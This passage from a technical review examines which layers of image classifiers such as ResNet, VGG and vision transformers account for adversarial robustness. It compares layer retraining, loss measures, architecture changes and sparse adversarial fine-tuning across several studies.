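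This is hard to reconcile with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that retraining late modules does not make a network robust. The gains also levelled off later, since retraining the first seven convolutions of this ResNet gave about 27%, and accuracy kept rising until the retrained early part included the third group. The VGG-16 fits their account better, because retraining its first seven convolutions gave 39.3%, close to the 42.5% from full adversarial training.

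The two studies differ in several ways that could affect their results. Siddiqui and Breuel trained this ResNet for 300 passes instead of 80 and mixed in clean images. Bakiskan and colleagues let the running averages in frozen batch normalisation layers keep updating, because freezing them would have hampered training. Handling these averages differently could change how well new late layers work with old early ones.

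Single layers give the clearest support for the conclusion that all layers contribute to robustness but early ones contribute more. Bakiskan and colleagues took the robust ResNet, reset one layer and retrained it on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to:

- 14.1% for the first convolution
- 24.8% for the convolution at the start of the third group
- 32.6% for the one at the start of the fourth group
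- 45.1% for the final classifier.

Retraining any one convolution other than the shortcuts on clean images lowered accuracy by at least nine percentage points. Retraining the same layers on attacked images left accuracy above 47% each time. Each result comes from a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

Although one fragile layer can ruin a robust network, retraining any one layer of the standard ResNet on attacked images did not make it robust. Its accuracy under attack remained below 10%, the level of guessing. Single-layer repairs in *DeepProv* achieved about 85% of that method's total improvement on average, but they were not tested against an attack designed to defeat them.

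### Loss as a measure of robustness

Bakiskan and colleagues based their main ranking on the loss under attack, because accuracy doesn't measure how wrong an answer is. A network that gives the wrong one of two classes a probability of 0.51 is no more accurate than one that gives it 0.99, but its loss is lower. When they kept the early layers of the robust ResNet and retrained the rest on clean images, the loss fell as they kept more layers. It was 38.1 with no robust layers, 19.8 with the first convolution and first group, 10.7 with the second group as well, and 6.8 with the third. The decline was close to exponential, so the first few robust layers brought the largest reductions.

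However, a network's loss can fall without the network becoming more robust. When a network is confidently wrong, its cross-entropy loss is roughly the gap between the scores of the wrong class and the right one. Halving all the class scores would halve this loss without correcting any answers.

The loss can also fall because the network has stopped distinguishing the classes. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Retraining the first convolution and first group of the standard ResNet on attacked images reduced its loss under attack from 38.1 to 2.23, close to the 1.63 of the fully robust network. Measured by loss, retraining these layers removed nearly all of the vulnerability, but the resulting network classified only 17% of clean images correctly.

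### From retraining to blame

Even a clean result, with early retraining working and late retraining failing, would not by itself identify the vulnerable part. Take inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ and the class means from the two-layer example, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$. The classes differ mainly in $x_1$, and a fragile network might rely only on $x_2$ for either of two reasons. Its early layer might discard $x_1$, or its late layer might ignore it. In both cases the score is $x_2$, and a change of 0.1 takes a class mean to the boundary. The last two columns show the smallest successful change after the best possible retraining of one layer:

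| Fault | Early layer outputs | Late layer's score | Early layer retrained | Late layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer discards $x_1$ | $(0, x_2)$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Late layer ignores $x_1$ | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_2$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Retraining the early layer works even when the late layer causes the vulnerability, because the early layer can put $x_1$ into the entry that the late layer uses. A network that becomes robust when its early layers are retrained is therefore poor evidence that those layers caused the vulnerability. It is better evidence if retraining only the late layers fails, because this suggests that the frozen early layers do not provide what a robust classifier needs.

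In a deep network, early layers can make robustness impossible without discarding anything from clean images. Suppose an attacker can alter a cat image $x$ and a dog image $y$, both within the budget, so that

$$h_l(x+\delta) = h_l(y+\delta').$$

If a layer produces identical features for two inputs of different classes, all later layers receive the same input for both, and retraining those layers cannot make them classify both correctly. Nearly identical features could also make correct classification very difficult.

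Retraining only the late layers of the ResNet failed, which suggests that the early layers matter. With the first convolution and the first two groups frozen, the network reached only 17.5%, even though the late layers held 94% of the weights, so a shortage of trainable weights does not explain the failure. With more layers frozen, training did not converge at all. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation had grown too large by the time it reached the late layers. But they used the same training settings throughout, and an easier start, such as smaller attacks, might have succeeded.

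At the cut after the first group, the same reasoning points to the late part. Retraining the early part on clean images gave 94.4% clean accuracy, so new early layers could supply the frozen late layers with usable features. When the early part was retrained on attacked images instead, clean accuracy was 17% and accuracy under attack was 13.6%. The experiment cannot show whether the frozen late layers were too sensitive for any early features to be safe, or whether the early part, with about 1% of the weights, was too small to produce safe ones.

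The order of training also matters. Two networks in the ResNet table, both split after the first group, combine an early part trained on clean images with a late part trained on attacked ones. The one whose late part was trained second reached 43.1%, and the one whose early part was trained second reached 0.2%. In the first network, the late layers could adapt to the fragile features they received. In the second, the late layers were frozen, and training the early part on clean images did not penalize fragile features. So the loss of robustness after retraining early layers on clean images does not prove that standard early layers always make a network fragile.

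In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) obtained results closer to this ResNet's than to Siddiqui and Breuel's. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training, then reset one or more groups of blocks and retrained them adversarially. Retraining only the first group lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images, while retraining later groups caused a milder decline. Retraining the second and third groups together gave the best balance between the two, and accuracy under attack stayed relatively stable during long training. They suggest that the fixed early features help later layers adapt.

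These results count against the claim that retraining early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness, at least if "early" means the first convolution and first group. In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, leaving those layers with standard training reduced robustness by only about five points, and retraining them alone achieved little. Retraining was nearly sufficient only when it extended through the third group and so covered 13 of the 17 convolutions outside the shortcuts.

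### Which layers a robust network can spare

A layer's apparent importance also depends on how far its weights may move. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, started from an adversarially trained network and measured how much damage a limited change to one layer could do:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta\theta_i\| \,\le\, 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|} \mathcal{R}(\theta + \Delta\theta_i) - \mathcal{R}(\theta).$$

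Here $\theta_i$ are the weights of layer $i$, $\Delta\theta_i$ is a change to those weights alone, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss under attack. To save time, Zhu and colleagues generated the attacked images once, before changing the weights.

In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the last convolution of the second group was the least critical layer, and fine-tuning it on clean images did not reduce robustness. Fine-tuning the network's second-to-last convolution gave the worst trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Bakiskan and colleagues found the opposite order for these two positions when they reset one layer at a time and retrained it on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell to 31.3% for the convolution in the second group, but only to 37.1% for the later one.

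The methods differ enough to explain this. Fine-tuning starts from robust weights and may stay close to them, while a reset layer is trained from scratch on clean images. The late layer also has 16 times as many weights, so a small relative change can reduce robustness in more ways. The second-group layer may therefore tolerate small adjustments and still be important for robustness.

### A smaller last stage

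In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the size of each part of a network before training. They adversarially trained 125 versions of a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The standard version has three stages of five residual blocks each, and they tried every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage.

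The five most robust networks each had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and about half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness. Cutting the last stage to 40% of its usual feature maps worked about as well as removing blocks from it, and raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from about 52% to between 54% and 55%. Removing the last stage entirely lowered accuracy by two points, so the network still needed some capacity in its late layers.

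The gains were smaller in other tests. Across several architectures and training methods on CIFAR-10, the same rule raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 to 1.6 points. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 30.5% to 31.1%. Some of these comparisons also widened the early stages to keep the total number of weights constant, but a VGG-11 that only lost maps from its last stage still improved from 39.8% to 40.7%. In a related result, *RobArch* (2023) found that four-stage networks were more robust when depth increased over the first three stages and dropped sharply in the last.

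Huang and colleagues explain the effect by sensitivity. For a fully connected network with random weights, they bound the expected Lipschitz constant by

$$\prod_j \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width and depth, but it treats all layers alike, so it cannot explain why the last stage is special. Nor does width always increase it. A common way to set initial weights uses $\sigma_j = \sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$, and with equal widths each factor is then $2\sqrt{2}$, however wide the layers are.

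Their measurements are more informative. They divided the change in the output under PGD by the size of the change to the image. Narrowing the last stage reduced this ratio for the whole network, while narrowing the first stage reduced it only within that stage. Narrowing the second stage also reduced the overall ratio but did not improve robustness, which suggests that the network needs enough early capacity to learn from attacked images.

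This is modest evidence that excess capacity in late layers adds some vulnerability. The networks were adversarially trained throughout, and none of the changes made more than a small difference, so the results do not show which layers make standard networks so much more fragile.

### Adversarial training of selected weights

Newer work often adapts an existing network by training only part of it. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes the practice of resetting and retraining only the last layer on top of frozen robust features, partly to preserve what earlier layers have learned. Bakiskan and colleagues' results suggest this is fairly safe, because the final classifier needed adversarial training least in their experiments. Their robust ResNet lost about three points when only the final classifier was retrained on clean images, and it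 lost nothing when a standard classifier was used on top of adversarially retrained layers.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, select individual weights to retrain rather than whole layers. They run one pass of adversarial training on a pretrained network, record the average size of each weight's gradient, and choose the 5% of weights with the largest averages. They then train only those weights on attacked images and leave the rest at their pretrained values. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this gave 49.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 49.0% for adversarial training of every weight.

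Most of their tests used vision transformers, which rely on attention layers instead of stacks of convolutions. In one of these, ViT-B, selective training reached 44.4% and full adversarial training 43.6%. The choice of weights was crucial:

| Weights trained in ViT-B | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Top 5% by gradient on attacked images | 44.4% |
| Top 5% by gradient on clean images | 25.4% |
| Largest 5% | 22.2% |
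| Random 5% | 11.9% |

Training only 1% of the weights, chosen by their gradients on attacked images, still gave 43.7%. In two other transformers, selective training was one to two points worse than full training.

So a network can become about as robust as full adversarial training would make it while most of its weights, in whatever layers, keep their values from standard training. Retraining may have failed at particular cuts because it was restricted to one side of the cut and the reset discarded pretrained weights, as much as because of where the vulnerability lies. The method does not rank early layers against late ones. Knowing which layers contain the selected weights would help, but the comparison would need care in a convolutional network. Early filters are applied at more positions than late ones, and a weight's gradient sums the contributions from all of them, so early weights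 could have larger gradients for that reason alone.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* proposes preserving robustness instead of adding it later, by stabilising the robust settings that shallow layers reach early in standard training. It reports better results than competing methods without changing the architecture, but it mainly addresses natural image corruption rather than deliberate attacks.
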